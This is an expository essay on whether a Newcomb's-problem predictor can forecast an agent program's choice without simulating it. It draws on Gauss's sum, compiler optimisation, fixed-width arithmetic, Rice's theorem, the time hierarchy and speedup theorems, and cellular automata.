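# Can a predictor faithfully predict an agent's computation without running that computation?

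## What is the question, and how does Newcomb's game raise it?

One can find out what a computer program will do by running a copy of it. Sometimes there is a shorter way. For example, someone who knows the right formula can find the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100 without adding them one by one. Computer science studies when such shortcuts exist and how much computation they take. The question also matters in decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose between acts. Newcomb's game, one of the best-known puzzles in that field, features a predictor who foresees a person's choice with great reliability, but it doesn't specify how the predictor does this.

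The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophers in a 1969 essay, as Schmidtz and Wright recount in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008). One player, the *agent*, faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (*one-boxing*) or take both (*two-boxing*), and keeps whatever is inside.

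The order of events matters, and the statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, sets it out with care. The *predictor*, whom many forum posts call Omega, first examines the agent and perhaps the agent's history. It then forecasts the choice. If it expects one-boxing, it puts the million in the opaque box; if it expects two-boxing, it leaves that box empty. From then on nothing can change the contents. Only now does the agent sit down to deliberate, with ample time, knowing the rules and the predictor's record but not the forecast. Four outcomes are possible:

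| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for taking one box depends on the predictor's *accuracy* R, the probability that the forecast matches the choice. Assume that R is the same for one-boxers and two-boxers. With R at 0.9, Neal calculates, an agent who takes one box can expect 0.9 × $1,000,000, or $900,000, and an agent who takes both can expect 0.1 × $1,001,000 plus 0.9 × $1,000, or $101,000. Taking one box has the higher expected payoff whenever R exceeds 0.5005. The argument for taking both boxes does not depend on R. The money is already in the opaque box or it is not, and in either column of the table the agent who takes both gets $1,000 more.

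People have disagreed about this from the start. *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, Martin Gardner's 1974 *Scientific American* column, printed Nozick's report on readers' letters about the game. Of the first 148 readers who tried to resolve it, 89 would take one box and 37 would take both. Another 13 thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent, five proposed some form of cheating, and four held that such a predictor could not exist without contradiction. Nozick also explained that two-boxers expect to go home with $1,000 and still think taking both boxes is best, although they are commonly misread as hoping to outwit the predictor.

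Decision theorists have turned the two arguments into general rules. Under *evidential decision theory* (EDT), an agent should choose the act that would be the best news, which here means taking only one box. Under *causal decision theory* (CDT), an agent should choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. Since the agent's choice cannot affect what the predictor has already put in the box, CDT in its usual form implies taking both boxes.

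Nozick used an example to show why good news might be a poor guide to choice. A man does not know which of two men is his father. One of them died young of an inherited disease, and the gene for it also makes people inclined to scholarship. The man would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but he reasons that choosing an academic career would be a sign that he has the gene, so he takes up baseball. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild" because the choice of career does not change who the father was.

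A more recent theory, *functional decision theory* (FDT), agrees with that verdict on cases of this type but still recommends one box in Newcomb's game. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) tells the agent to choose as if it were fixing the output of its own decision function, the rule that takes its beliefs and goals and returns an act, wherever that output matters. Unlike a gene, a predictor works out what the agent will decide, so if it makes no mistake, its answer must agree with the agent's. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both must show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither causes the other's display. They call this relation subjunctive dependence; a plainer name is *logical dependence*.

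### The agent as a program

Neal stipulates that the agents in the standard game are human beings. But it is hard to say exactly what "running" a human being would mean or how much computation it would take, and forum discussions of the game have often treated the agent as a program. In a comment on Solvent's LessWrong post *My summary of Eliezer's position on free will* (2012), a user called kilobug described the chooser as a state, which includes its knowledge and inputs, and an algorithm that leads from that state to an action.

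A *program* is a finite list of instructions, each simple enough for a machine to carry out without judgement, such as adding two numbers, comparing them, or going back to line 3. The *input* is whatever the program receives from outside. The machine's *state* at any moment consists of the values in its memory and the line of the program it has reached. Each instruction turns one state into the next, which counts as one *step*. The *output* is what the program leaves when it halts, in this game either "one box" or "both boxes". The program's *running time* is counted in steps from start to output, rather than in seconds, because a faster machine goes through the same steps in less time.

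In an invented example, an agent weighs 1,000 considerations. Its input is a list of 1,000 marks, each +1 (in favour of one box) or −1 (in favour of both). The program sets a total to 0, adds the marks in order, and outputs "one box" if the total is above 0 and "both boxes" otherwise. After 400 additions, its state consists of the subtotal and its place in the list. If each addition and the final comparison count as one step each, the running time is 1,001 steps.

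*Simulating* this agent means carrying out a computation whose states correspond, step by step, to the agent's own. The physical material doesn't matter, so a clerk who goes down the same list with a pencil and writes out every subtotal is simulating the agent. A simulation can also look quite different from what it simulates. A clerk who only counts the +1 marks is still simulating the agent, because that count and the place in the list together determine the agent's subtotal at that point.

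A *function* specifies which output belongs to each input, an *algorithm* is a procedure that produces those outputs, and a *run* is one execution of that procedure. Suppose another program sorts the list so that all the +1 marks come first, then looks at the 501st mark. For every possible list, it outputs "one box" exactly when the invented agent does, so it computes the same function. But it uses a different algorithm, and nothing in the sorting has to correspond to the agent's subtotals.

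Treating the agent as a program also removes an old doubt about the game. In Gardner's column, Nozick remarked that determinism does not guarantee predictability even in principle, because the laws that fix events might not be recursive, meaning that no program could compute what follows from them. This cannot happen when the agent is itself a program. Anyone with the program, its starting state, its input and enough time can predict the choice by running it, and the run must end because the rules of the game ensure that the agent chooses. The remaining question is whether the predictor can do better than running the program.

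### How the predictor might know

Nozick left the predictor's method open. In his restatement for Gardner, the predictor might be a graduate student from another planet who measures the state of people's brains, or it might be God. Neal later required a predictor that is part of the physical world and cannot see the future directly. In the discussion under cousin_it's *Formalizing Newcomb's* (2009), also on LessWrong, one commenter suggested a predictor that cheats by using a conjuring trick to put the million in the box after the agent has chosen. Excluding clairvoyance and cheating leaves three broad methods.

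The predictor may simulate the agent. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, the philosopher David Lewis (1979) called this the predictive process "par excellence". The predictor makes a replica of the agent, puts it in a replica of the agent's predicament, and sees what it does. The replica could be an atom-for-atom duplicate, or a pattern of bits in a computer or beads on an abacus. Lewis set aside every other kind of predictive process with the words "if such there be".

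A predictor can predict at least some programs without running them, by reasoning about their code. For example, if we change the threshold in the invented agent so that it outputs "one box" whenever the total is above −2,000, it will always output "one box", because a thousand marks of +1 or −1 can never add up to less than −1,000. A predictor who notices this knows the output for every possible list without adding any marks.

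Something similar may hold for people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, commenting under cousin_it's post, observed that people seem strongly attached to their opinions about Newcomb's problem, and that a mind with an understandable reason for its final move is not very hard to "simulate at a high-level". Although he says "simulate", a predictor who understands the reason for a move need not go through every state that led to it. The essay *Notes on "Can you control the past?"* draws a related distinction between a whole person and that person's decision algorithm, which is a much smaller part of them. A predictor could run only that part. Whether that counts as running the agent depends on which computation is meant, and a good deal of the disagreement on this subject comes from not specifying it.

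The predictor may instead rely on statistics about similar people, without looking inside the agent. Neal describes a predictor that sorts people into categories, such as people with a college education and high blood pressure, and in the simplest version forecasts whichever choice has been more common in the agent's category. Neal also discusses a story in which an oracle asks a contestant only whether she is a philosophy student. If she is one and knows that nearly all philosophy students take both boxes, she can infer before choosing that the opaque box is empty, and she is no longer facing Newcomb's problem. A statistical predictor therefore has to use categories whose usual choices the agent does not know, or knows only through its own inclination.

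### Why the method matters

A step-by-step simulation of the invented agent takes about as many steps as the agent does, while reasoning about the altered version takes only a little arithmetic. The original version, with its threshold at 0, may have no such shortcut. After 999 marks the total can be +1, so the last mark decides the choice, and in the worst case a predictor who wants certainty has to look at every mark. The commenters under Solvent's post argued over which of these cases is typical. Kilobug held that there is usually no way to know the outcome without simulating what leads up to it. An anonymous commenter replied that the predictor need only prove that the agent's output equals that of some simpler algorithm, and run the simpler one. A third, asr, objected that no general procedure can do this for arbitrary programs.

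They also differ in accuracy. If the program is deterministic and the predictor has the right input, an error-free simulation or a valid proof about the code gives R = 1. The accuracy of statistical prediction is limited by how uniform the categories are. Neal thinks that only a simulation of human agents' thoughts could predict them almost perfectly.

A forecast is *faithful* relative to a stated standard, which may require it to match the agent's choice on this one occasion, its complete output, its outputs for all inputs, or every step of its run. Newcomb's game requires only the first, which is the least demanding. According to *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, the predictor rewards agents who take only the opaque box, regardless of which algorithm they use. The anonymous commenter under Solvent's post likewise observed that the predictor needs only one bit of the agent's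 output, in one particular state.

The hardest disagreement is over whether the predictor's method affects what the agent should do. Lewis would take both boxes however reliable the predictive process was. brianm, a commenter on cousin_it's post, would take one box whatever the method, unless he was confident that he could bluff the predictor. For others, the right choice depends on the method. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that a simulated agent leads a "double life" inside the predictor's head, and that this explains how its decision can affect what is in the box. Neal similarly argues that a simulated agent could not tell that it was the simulated one, and that its choice would cause the box to be full or empty, so even CDT recommends taking one box in that case. He thinks the agent should take both boxes if the predictor uses statistics instead.

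A predictor that reasons about the agent's code fits neither of Neal's cases. It need not create a second agent whose choice could fill the box, but its forecast follows from this agent's own program rather than from what similar agents have done. Yudkowsky and Soares would treat it like a simulator, since they recommend taking one box whether the predictor represents the agent with a mental model, notes on scratch paper or a simulation. Someone who takes one box only because they might be the simulation has no reason to do so if the predictor doesn't simulate them, so they need to know whether prediction without simulation is possible.

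A computation is a *shortcut* if it gives the agent's output in fewer steps than the agent's own run and does not simulate that run, meaning that it does not pass through states that correspond step by step to the run's states. The question is whether a predictor given the agent's program, starting state and input can use a shortcut to obtain the agent's choice, with certainty or with a stated accuracy R.

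## What does Gauss's sum show about a fast computation that replaces a slow one?

The sum of the numbers from 1 to 100 was first used in this debate in February 2012, in the comments under Solvent's LessWrong post about free will. Kilobug held that prediction usually takes simulation, restating a claim from Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays on free will. In one of them, *The Ultimate Source*, he writes that nobody can compute the future "without computing the Present as an intermediate". A commenter who has since deleted their account used the sum to show that this claim was wrong. If you ask someone to add up the numbers from 1 to 100 and they start counting, you can use a completely different algorithm to know that they will get 5050. The commenter argued that Omega could use a proof to do the same with an agent.

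The example comes from a story in which the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss, as a schoolboy, found the total while his classmates were still adding. The story is partly legend. Brian Hayes collected more than a hundred versions for *Gauss's Day of Reckoning* (American Scientist, 2006) and found that their original source, an 1856 memoir, doesn't mention the numbers 1 to 100 or Gauss's method.

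### Two ways to reach 5050

The slow way to sum the whole numbers from 1 to 100 is a loop that starts with 1, adds 2, then adds 3, and continues up to 100. This takes 99 additions, and the subtotal goes through 1, 3, 6, 10, 15 and so on, up to 4,950 and finally 5,050.

The fast way is the formula n(n + 1)/2, where n is the last number in the series. For n = 100, adding 1 gives 101, multiplying by 100 gives 10,100, and halving gives 5,050. If n is a million, the loop needs 999,999 additions, while the formula still needs three operations, although on longer numbers. If n is 3, the loop needs only two additions, so the formula is not a shortcut.

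A proof by induction shows that the two agree for every n. For n = 1, the loop has nothing to add and its output is 1, and the formula gives 1 × 2/2 = 1. Now suppose that they agree for some number k, so that the loop's subtotal after adding k is k(k + 1)/2. The loop's next step is to add k + 1, which gives

k(k + 1)/2 + (k + 1) = (k + 1)(k + 2)/2.

The right-hand side is the formula with k + 1 in place of k. So if the loop and the formula agree at one number, they also agree at the next. They agree at 1, so they agree at every whole number after it.

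This proof covers every pass of the loop by using a single pass with k left unspecified, so following it doesn't require adding the numbers from 1 to 100. Running both procedures on n = 100 and comparing the results would take more work and prove less, since they might still disagree at n = 101. The proof makes the formula a *certified shortcut*, which is a shortcut that someone has proved to give the same output as the program it replaces.

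The formula skips the loop's subtotals, and its own intermediate results, 101 and 10,100, are not among them. A smaller n gives any particular subtotal. After 37 numbers, for example, the subtotal is 37 × 38/2 = 703. But a predictor who did this for every n from 1 to 100 would produce every subtotal in order, and so would be simulating the loop with about three times as many operations.

The loop and the formula are two algorithms for one function, and a run of one looks nothing like a run of the other. Hayes describes three versions of the fast method. The first folds the series in the middle to make 50 pairs that each add up to 101, and calculates 50 × 101. The second writes the series once forwards and once backwards, which makes 100 such pairs, and halves 100 × 101. The third multiplies the average, 50½, by 100. He notes that they are mathematically equivalent but differ in their computational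 details and in the reasoning that leads to them. So the claim that a predictor must "compute what the agent computes" could mean that it must compute the same function or that it must run the same algorithm. The anonymous commenter's example shows that a predictor can compute the same function without running the same algorithm.

Some methods have more in common with the loop than Gauss's formula does, without fully simulating it. Hayes tried adding the numbers by hand and found it hard not to notice shortcuts. The numbers from 1 to 10 add up to 55, those from 11 to 20 to 155, and those from 21 to 30 to 255. A pupil who spots the pattern can write down the other seven group totals and then add all ten. The pupil's running total goes 55, 210, 465, and so on, which matches the loop's subtotal at every tenth number and skips the nine in between.

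### Compilers that remove the loop

Software already makes this kind of substitution. A compiler translates the code people write into machine instructions, and most compilers are also designed to make it faster. In *When compilers surprise you*, Matt Godbolt (2025) gave two compilers a loop that adds up all the whole numbers below a given value v. GCC kept a loop but added two numbers in each pass, so its version produces only every second subtotal. Clang replaced the loop with instructions that calculate v + (v − 1)(v − 2)/2 − 1, which Godbolt simplified by hand to v(v − 1)/2. With v = 101, this gives 5,050.

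Clang doesn't have Gauss's formula stored in a list of tricks. The blog post *How LLVM optimizes power sums* (2019) explains how LLVM, the compiler toolkit that Clang belongs to, derives such formulas from general rules. LLVM describes a variable in a loop by its starting value and by how much it grows in each pass, and the growth may itself grow. Suppose a variable starts at a, first increases by b, and then increases by c more each time than the time before. After i passes its value is

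a + bi + ci(i − 1)/2.

In Gauss's loop, the total starts at 0, the first increase is 1, and each later increase is 1 larger than the last. Substituting a = 0, b = 1 and c = 1 gives i + i(i − 1)/2, which equals i(i + 1)/2. LLVM inserts this calculation after the loop. Nothing then uses the loop's result, so a later compiler stage deletes the loop. The same rules work for sums of squares, cubes and other polynomials. If the rules don't cover an operation, LLVM marks the variable as unknown.

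This is close to what the anonymous commenter wanted from Omega. The compiler works out from the code alone that a simpler calculation gives the same result, and substitutes it without running the original. This shows that the idea is practical, at least for loops with regular arithmetic, but it isn't evidence that anyone could do the same for a program that deliberates as a person does. Even for sums, the replacement doesn't always save time. In the post's measurements for a sum of sixth powers, the loop was at least as fast as the formula until the count went above 5.

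### Four standards of faithfulness

To see how closely a shortcut has to match an agent, we can turn the loop into one. Suppose an agent receives a number n, adds up the numbers from 1 to n, announces the total, and takes only the opaque box if the total is even. If it is odd, the agent takes both boxes. With n = 100, the agent announces 5050 and takes one box. Applied to this agent, the four standards of faithfulness come out as follows:

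| Standard | What must match | An easy way to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Same choice in one situation | "One box" when n = 100 | Count the odd numbers from 1 to 100 |
| Same output on one input | "5050" and "one box" when n = 100 | Read both off a card |
| Same function | The total and the choice for every n | Use n(n + 1)/2 and check whether the result is even |
| Same sequence of states | Every subtotal, in order, for every n | None, since the predictor has to go through all the subtotals |

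A computation that meets one of these standards also meets those above it. Gauss's formula, followed by a check for evenness, meets every standard except the sequence of states.

Newcomb's game only requires the predictor to predict the agent's choice, which is much easier here than finding the total. There are 50 odd numbers between 1 and 100, and an even number of odd numbers always has an even sum, so the total is even. A predictor who notices this can put the million in the box without knowing that the total is 5050. It doesn't need the totals even if it plays against the agent many times with different values of n. The total is even exactly when n leaves a remainder of 0 or 3 on division by 4, so the last two digits of n are enough to predict the choice.

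The card is faithful for n = 100, but somebody must have found out what to write on it, by running the loop or in some other way. If they guessed, the forecast may still match the choice, but the predictor has no reason to trust it. A certified shortcut provides both the right answer and a reason to trust it.

Kilobug and the anonymous commenter had different standards in mind. Kilobug accepted the sum as a simple case and said that such cases were the reason for writing "usually", but then considered an algorithm that would produce exactly the same output as kilobug from the same inputs, including everything kilobug says about free will and consciousness. That algorithm would have to compute the same function as a whole person. The commenter was considering only the choice between one box and two, and answered that a quick scan of someone's algorithm has a good chance of revealing that choice.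 Both may be right, because a person's complete behaviour could be impossible to reproduce with little computation even if it is easy to predict whether they will take one box or two.

### The right sum and the machine's answer

The proof by induction covers whole numbers of any size, but real machines store numbers in a limited space. Suppose the agent's hardware uses 8 bits for each number, which allows only the values from 0 to 255. When a result is larger than 255, the hardware subtracts 256 repeatedly until the result is back in range.

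The loop adds correctly up to 22, when the subtotal is 253. Adding 23 should give 276, but the hardware drops 256 and stores 20. By the end it has dropped 256 nineteen times, or 4,864 in total, so the final total is 5,050 − 4,864 = 186. A predictor who says 5,050 has the correct sum but mispredicts the agent, which will announce 186.

Running the formula on the same hardware gives another wrong answer. The product 100 × 101 is 10,100, which the hardware stores as 116 after dropping 39 × 256. Halving 116 gives 58, and this step causes the error. Additions and multiplications give the correct remainder whether the hardware drops multiples of 256 during the calculation or at the end. But half of 39 × 256 is 39 × 128, which is not a multiple of 256 because 39 is odd. The result is therefore 128 less than the correct remainder, 186.

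LLVM's programmers had to deal with this problem. They warn in a source code comment that "division isn't safe in modular arithmetic", where numbers wrap around. They therefore multiply with extra bits and discard them after the division. One extra bit is enough here. Nine bits hold values up to 511, so 10,100 becomes 372, and half of 372 is 186. The instructions in *How LLVM optimizes power sums* likewise use 33 bits for the products to get a correct 32-bit result.

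The three versions of Gauss's method are all correct on paper, but they also give different results on this machine, and only folding predicts the agent's output. Folding gives 186, because it computes 50 × 101 and doesn't halve anything after the hardware has dropped part of a number. Doubling the series and then halving gives 58. The average, 50½, is not a whole number, so if the hardware rounds it down to 50, the product is 5,000 and the machine stores 136.

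A certified shortcut therefore needs a proof about the machine that runs the program. That proof is fairly easy here. Each addition in the loop drops either nothing or 256, so the final total must be the remainder when n(n + 1)/2 is divided by 256. The proof must also cover the loop's stopping condition. Suppose the loop stops once its counter is greater than n, and n is 255. An 8-bit counter goes from 255 back to 0, so it never exceeds n. The loop never ends and the agent never announces a total, but the corrected formula still gives 128.

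Whether these differences affect the game depends on how the agent uses the total. If it takes one box when the total is even, the limited hardware makes no difference, since subtracting 256 doesn't change whether a number is even. If it takes one box only when the total is above 200, a predictor who relies on the true sum will expect one-boxing, but the agent gets 186 and takes both boxes. With a threshold of 100, the same predictor is right by luck, and one who relies on the figure of 58 is wrong. Even a predictor who only has to forecast a single choice must forecast the one the agent makes on its actual hardware.

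People make mistakes too. Hayes recounts that, in the 1856 memoir, many of Gauss's classmates had wrong answers on their slates. To predict what a particular pupil will write, a predictor needs that pupil's answer, even if it is wrong. If the pupil always forgets the last number in a series, the predictor can subtract n from Gauss's formula and get 4,950, an equally good shortcut. But if the pupil misreads a figure because of a noise at that moment, no formula for the correct sum will help. The predictor would have to know about the noise and how the pupil reacts to it. The people who play Newcomb's game are more like these pupils than like an error-free loop, so a proof of what an ideal reasoner would choose predicts a real person's choice only if that person's mistakes do not change it.

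### The function that returns 42

*Omega lies*, another forum post on Newcomb's problem, argues that an Omega that simulates the agent has to deceive the simulated version, because it tells that version it has already made its prediction when it has not. A commenter on the post suggested that Omega might avoid this by predicting the agent without simulating it, as people can predict what some programs will do without executing them. Someone objected that a perfect prediction always involves running a model of the thing predicted, even if only in the predictor's mind.

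The reply to this objection was a short program with one loop inside another. The outer loop runs 1,000 times, and the inner loop runs 999 times on each pass, for a total of 999,000 inner passes. The program changes a variable called "epiphenomenon" but returns 42 whatever the variable's value, so a programmer can tell the output by reading the code.

The objector was not convinced, arguing that the program reduces to the instruction "return 42" because the loops play no part in the output. On this view, anyone who predicts the program perfectly still simulates "the (compressed) components involved in that decision", or carries out a functionally equivalent procedure, and so has run the program without its useless parts.

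The reply is partly right about this program, since the loops contribute nothing to the number 42. But a reader who wants to be certain of the result has to check that both loops end and that neither causes an error. The inner loop divides by its own counter to find a remainder, and the counter starts at 1. If it started at 0, the program would try to divide by zero on the first pass, stop with an error, and return nothing. The reader can check all this by looking at where the counters start and stop, without working out any value of "epiphenomenon". So the reader can reason about the loops, which bear on the outcome, without running them.

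Gauss's sum is a harder case for the objector because the loop has no useless parts. Omitting any of its 99 additions would change the total, yet the formula goes through none of the subtotals they produce. The objector could still say that the formula counts as running the loop because the two are "functionally equivalent". But then running an agent means only arriving at its output, so every correct prediction method runs the agent. The anonymous commenter under Solvent's post could accept this and still be right that Omega need not execute the agent's own algorithm. If running the agent instead means going through states that correspond to its own, the objector's claim is substantial, but the formula is a counterexample.

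The objector also held that the parts of two equivalent programs' compressed versions must match one to one (that is, the versions must be isomorphic). In Solvent's thread, asr had a similar intuition about predicting arbitrary programs but admitted having no proof of it. (asr's other objections, from complexity theory, do not depend on this intuition.) The formula's three operations cannot match the loop's 99 additions one to one. A rule that turned the number 100, which the formula uses, into the full list of subtotals would itself be doing the additions, so they would still not be part of the formula.

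In the same discussion, a commenter had imagined that all human beings take one box, so Omega could predict anyone's choice just by knowing that they are human. The objector asked how Omega could be justified in believing this generalisation unless it had simulated the relevant parts of a human being at least once. A proof by induction justifies Gauss's formula. The proof requires understanding what the loop does in a single pass, but it does not depend on having run the loop to 100. Omega would likewise need to understand something about how people decide, but this need not involve working through anyone's decision.

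The objector's best point is about people rather than short programs. Deciding between one box and two takes a lot of thought, so much of a person's mind may bear on the choice. Others replied that a complicated process can have an easily predicted outcome. For instance, the less someone knows about chess, the more certain we can be that they will lose to a grandmaster. The objector agreed that a rough model is enough to predict the chess result, but thought that predicting Newcomb choices very accurately would take a much more detailed one, because people are far more evenly divided between the two options.

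A process can have a shortcut even if every part of it affects the result, as every number from 1 to 100 affects Gauss's total. His formula works because the numbers are evenly spaced. Hayes notes that the sum of any list is its average multiplied by its length, but that for most lists the only way to find the average is to add everything up first. In an evenly spaced list, the average of the first and last numbers is the average of the whole list. With a hundred arbitrary numbers, we can't infer anything about the other 98 from the first and last.

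## When does a shortcut exist, and when is there provably none?

An agent's program may not have the regularity that makes Gauss's formula work. In a comment on Solvent's post, asr objected that Omega cannot find a shortcut for an arbitrary program. This objection contains five claims, some much stronger than others.

| asr's claim | Status |
|---|---|
| No general method can tell whether two programs do the same thing | Theorem (Rice) |
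| No general method gets every program's result faster than the program does | Theorem, apart from small factors (Hartmanis and Stearns) |
| No general method finds the best program for every task | True, but asr's proof has a gap |
| Every problem has asymptotically optimal algorithms | False (Blum) |
| A predictor of arbitrary programs needs states equivalent to theirs | Conjecture |

An algorithm is *asymptotically optimal* if, on large inputs, no rival beats it by more than a constant factor.

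### Checking that two programs agree

The anonymous commenter wanted Omega to prove that an agent's output equals that of a simpler algorithm. No method can decide, for every pair of programs, whether their outputs are equal. This limit follows from the *halting problem*, the task of determining, for any program and any input, whether the run ever ends.

Suppose a checker could always correctly determine whether a program halts on a given input. We could then write a second program that takes the text of any program as its input and uses the checker to find out whether that program halts when run on its own text. If the checker returns "halts", the second program loops forever, and if it returns "loops", the second program halts. When run on its own text, the second program therefore halts if it loops and loops if it halts. This is impossible, so the checker cannot exist.

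Rice's theorem extends this result to nearly every question about what a program computes. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) introduces it with the question of whether a program computes n + 1 for every n. Given any program T and input I, one can write a new program that runs T on I, ignores the result, and outputs n + 1. The new program computes n + 1 for every n if T halts on I, and otherwise never outputs anything. Anyone who could always recognise programs for n + 1 could therefore solve the halting problem. The same construction works for any other property of a program's outputs, unless all programs have the property or none do.

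Bédard's new program may run forever, whereas the agent in Newcomb's game always chooses. This guarantee makes it possible to predict any single choice, but not to tell whether two agents agree in all situations. Suppose an agent receives a number n and runs T on I for n steps. It takes both boxes if T has halted by then, and one box otherwise. The agent always chooses, but it matches the program "always take one box" for every n exactly when T never halts. A general method for comparing agents that always choose would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such method exists.

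Rice's theorem allows methods that sometimes reach no answer, as LLVM does when its rules do not apply. Omega could also prove that many agents are equivalent to simpler programs, but it would sometimes find no proof.

### The program that does the opposite

Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the basic result on computing speed, which Rice's theorem does not cover, in *On the Computational Complexity of Algorithms* (1965). Their *time hierarchy theorem* shows that some tasks need more time than others, whatever program one uses.

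We can turn the proof into an agent called the contrarian. Its input is the text of a program p, of length n. The contrarian runs p on that text for at most n² steps. If p outputs "one box" within that limit, the contrarian outputs "both boxes". Otherwise, it outputs "one box".

Now suppose that some program q always makes the same choice as the contrarian and never takes more than n² steps. When the contrarian is given the text of q, q finishes within the limit, so the contrarian gets q's output and chooses the opposite. This contradicts the assumption that q always makes the same choice. Every program that matches the contrarian must therefore sometimes take more than n² steps. This happens on arbitrarily long inputs, because adding unused lines to q makes its text longer without changing its choices.

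The contrarian itself takes slightly more than n² steps, because it has to interpret p's instructions and keep count. According to *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011), the theorem implies that some functions can be computed in on the order of n² × (log n)² steps but not in on the order of n² steps. A program like the contrarian therefore provably has no shortcut that saves much more than a logarithmic factor on all inputs.

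Zwirn and Delahaye use the theorem to show that nobody can speed up a universal machine, a program that can run any other program, by more than a factor of about (log n)². This is essentially asr's second claim, because a method that quickly produced the output of every program would be a universal machine faster than this limit allows.

These results model a computer as a Turing machine, a simple imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on tapes. They ignore constant factors because, apart from the time needed to read the input, one can always cut such a machine's steps by a factor of ten or a thousand by packing many symbols into one and doing many old steps in each new one. GCC's loop, which adds two numbers per pass, does something similar. But the new machine still goes through the old machine's run, several steps at a time, so it is closer to a simulation than to a shortcut.

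Seth Lloyd's *A Turing test for free will* (2013) applies the same proof to decisions. Lloyd imagines a table with a row for every possible decider and a column for every yes-or-no problem. Each entry is the decider's answer within a time limit, and silence counts as no. Suppose a general method could work out any entry within the limit. Then one of the deciders could use it to look up decider k's answer to problem k and give the opposite answer. This decider has a number too, so its answer to the problem with that number would have to be the opposite of itself. Lloyd concludes that any general method for predicting decisions must sometimes take longer than the decider.

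Lloyd also draws a much stronger conclusion, that "You can't short cut the decision making process", and that predicting our decisions takes on average at least as much computation as making them. The proof doesn't support this. It shows only that each general method is slow on at least one decision, and these decisions may be rare or contrived. Lloyd himself says it is possible to predict some deciders all of the time.

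### Problems with no fastest program

asr's fourth claim was that every problem has a set of optimal algorithms, which no predictor could beat by more than a constant factor. Many problems do have such algorithms. For example, sorting a list of n items by comparing pairs takes a number of comparisons of the order of n log n in the worst case, and a standard method called mergesort achieves this.

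Manuel Blum showed in *A Machine-Independent Theory of the Complexity of Recursive Functions* (1967) that some problems have no fastest program. His *speedup theorem* guarantees that, however large a saving we choose in advance, there is a function whose programs can always be improved by that much. For an exponential saving, this means that any program for the function can be replaced by another that takes at most t steps wherever the first takes 2^t, except on a finite number of inputs. The second program can be improved in the same way, and so on without end. On an input large enough to avoid the exceptions, the first program might take 2^1,000 steps, the second at most 1,000, and a third at most 10.

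If an agent computed a function like the one in Blum's speedup theorem, there would always be a faster program, however fast the agent was. This has limited use for a predictor. Blum constructed the function specially for his proof, and his theorem shows that a faster program exists without giving a way to find it. A predictor with only one input to consider may also be facing one of the exceptions, on which the other program need not be faster.

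asr's remaining claim was that no general method can find the best program for a task, even given a promise that a better one exists. To prove it, asr imagined a program that ignores its input and simply runs T on I, and argued that an optimised version would reveal whether T halts. But asr measured efficiency by how running time grows with the size of the input. If T halts, this program takes about the same time on every input, so it is already optimal by that measure and the optimiser could return it unchanged.

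A different program closes the gap. It receives a list of +1 and −1 marks, like the agent that weighs 1,000 considerations, and runs T on I for as many steps as there are marks. If T has not halted by then, it outputs "one box". If T has halted, it outputs "one box" when the number of +1 marks is even and "both boxes" when it is odd. There are two possibilities:

- If T never halts, the output is always "one box", so an optimal program stops after some fixed number of steps, however long the list.
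- If T halts, any correct program has to read every mark on a long list, because changing a single mark changes the answer.

We could find out whether T halts by running it while testing, for c = 1, 2, 3 and so on, whether the optimised program stops within c steps on every list of up to c marks. If it does, it also stops within c steps on every longer list, since it can read at most one mark per step. Either T eventually halts or the optimised program eventually passes this test for some c, but not both. A general optimiser would therefore solve the halting problem, so asr's conclusion is correct.

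### One agent and one choice

A predictor in Newcomb's game predicts one agent in one situation and needs to output only one bit. Either a program that prints "one box" or a program that prints "both boxes" must be right, and that one-line program is almost certainly faster than the agent. Zwirn and Delahaye observe that the fastest program for any fixed result is one that prints it.

Even for the contrarian, a one-line program can immediately give its choice on any particular text p. Hartmanis and Stearns proved a limit on programs that must match the contrarian on every input, which no one-line program does. An agent that could only face a million situations would also have a fast substitute, a table with a million entries.

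For a single choice, a faster program always exists, but the difficulty is knowing which of the two programs it is. Finding out may take as much computation as running the agent.

The limits that asr's theorems place on Omega therefore depend on which agents it has to predict. If it must predict every program, including contrarians, it needs a general method, and for some agents that method will save almost no computation. But if Omega can refuse to play against agents it doesn't understand, or plays only against humans, it could have a shortcut for every agent it meets without contradicting the theorems. Kilobug's claim that prediction *usually* takes simulation needs a different kind of support, because it is about typical agents.

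### Computational irreducibility

In *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* (1985), Stephen Wolfram notes that one can always calculate what a physical system will do by simulating each step, and conjectures that in most cases there is no quicker way. He calls systems without such a shortcut *computationally irreducible*. In a later book, quoted in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism* (Krumm and Müller, 2021), he writes that he "strongly" suspects that the overall behaviour of our brains is irreducible too.

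Wolfram's main examples are *cellular automata*. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each black or white. At each step, a cell's new colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours, and a rule assigns a new colour to each combination, so there are 2^8, or 256, possible rules. Wolfram numbered them from 0 to 255.

Some of these rules have shortcuts. Under rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black, and white otherwise. If we apply the rule twice, the cell's own starting colour is counted twice and cancels out, so the cell is black if exactly one of the two cells two places away was black at the start. By the same reasoning, its colour after four steps depends on the cells four places away, and after 1,024 steps on the cells 1,024 places away. If we start with a single black cell, row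 1,024 has exactly two black cells, 1,024 places to the left and right of the first. Working this out row by row would take over a million cell updates. For row 1,000, which is not a power of two, we can combine jumps of 512, 256, 128, 64, 32 and 8 steps.

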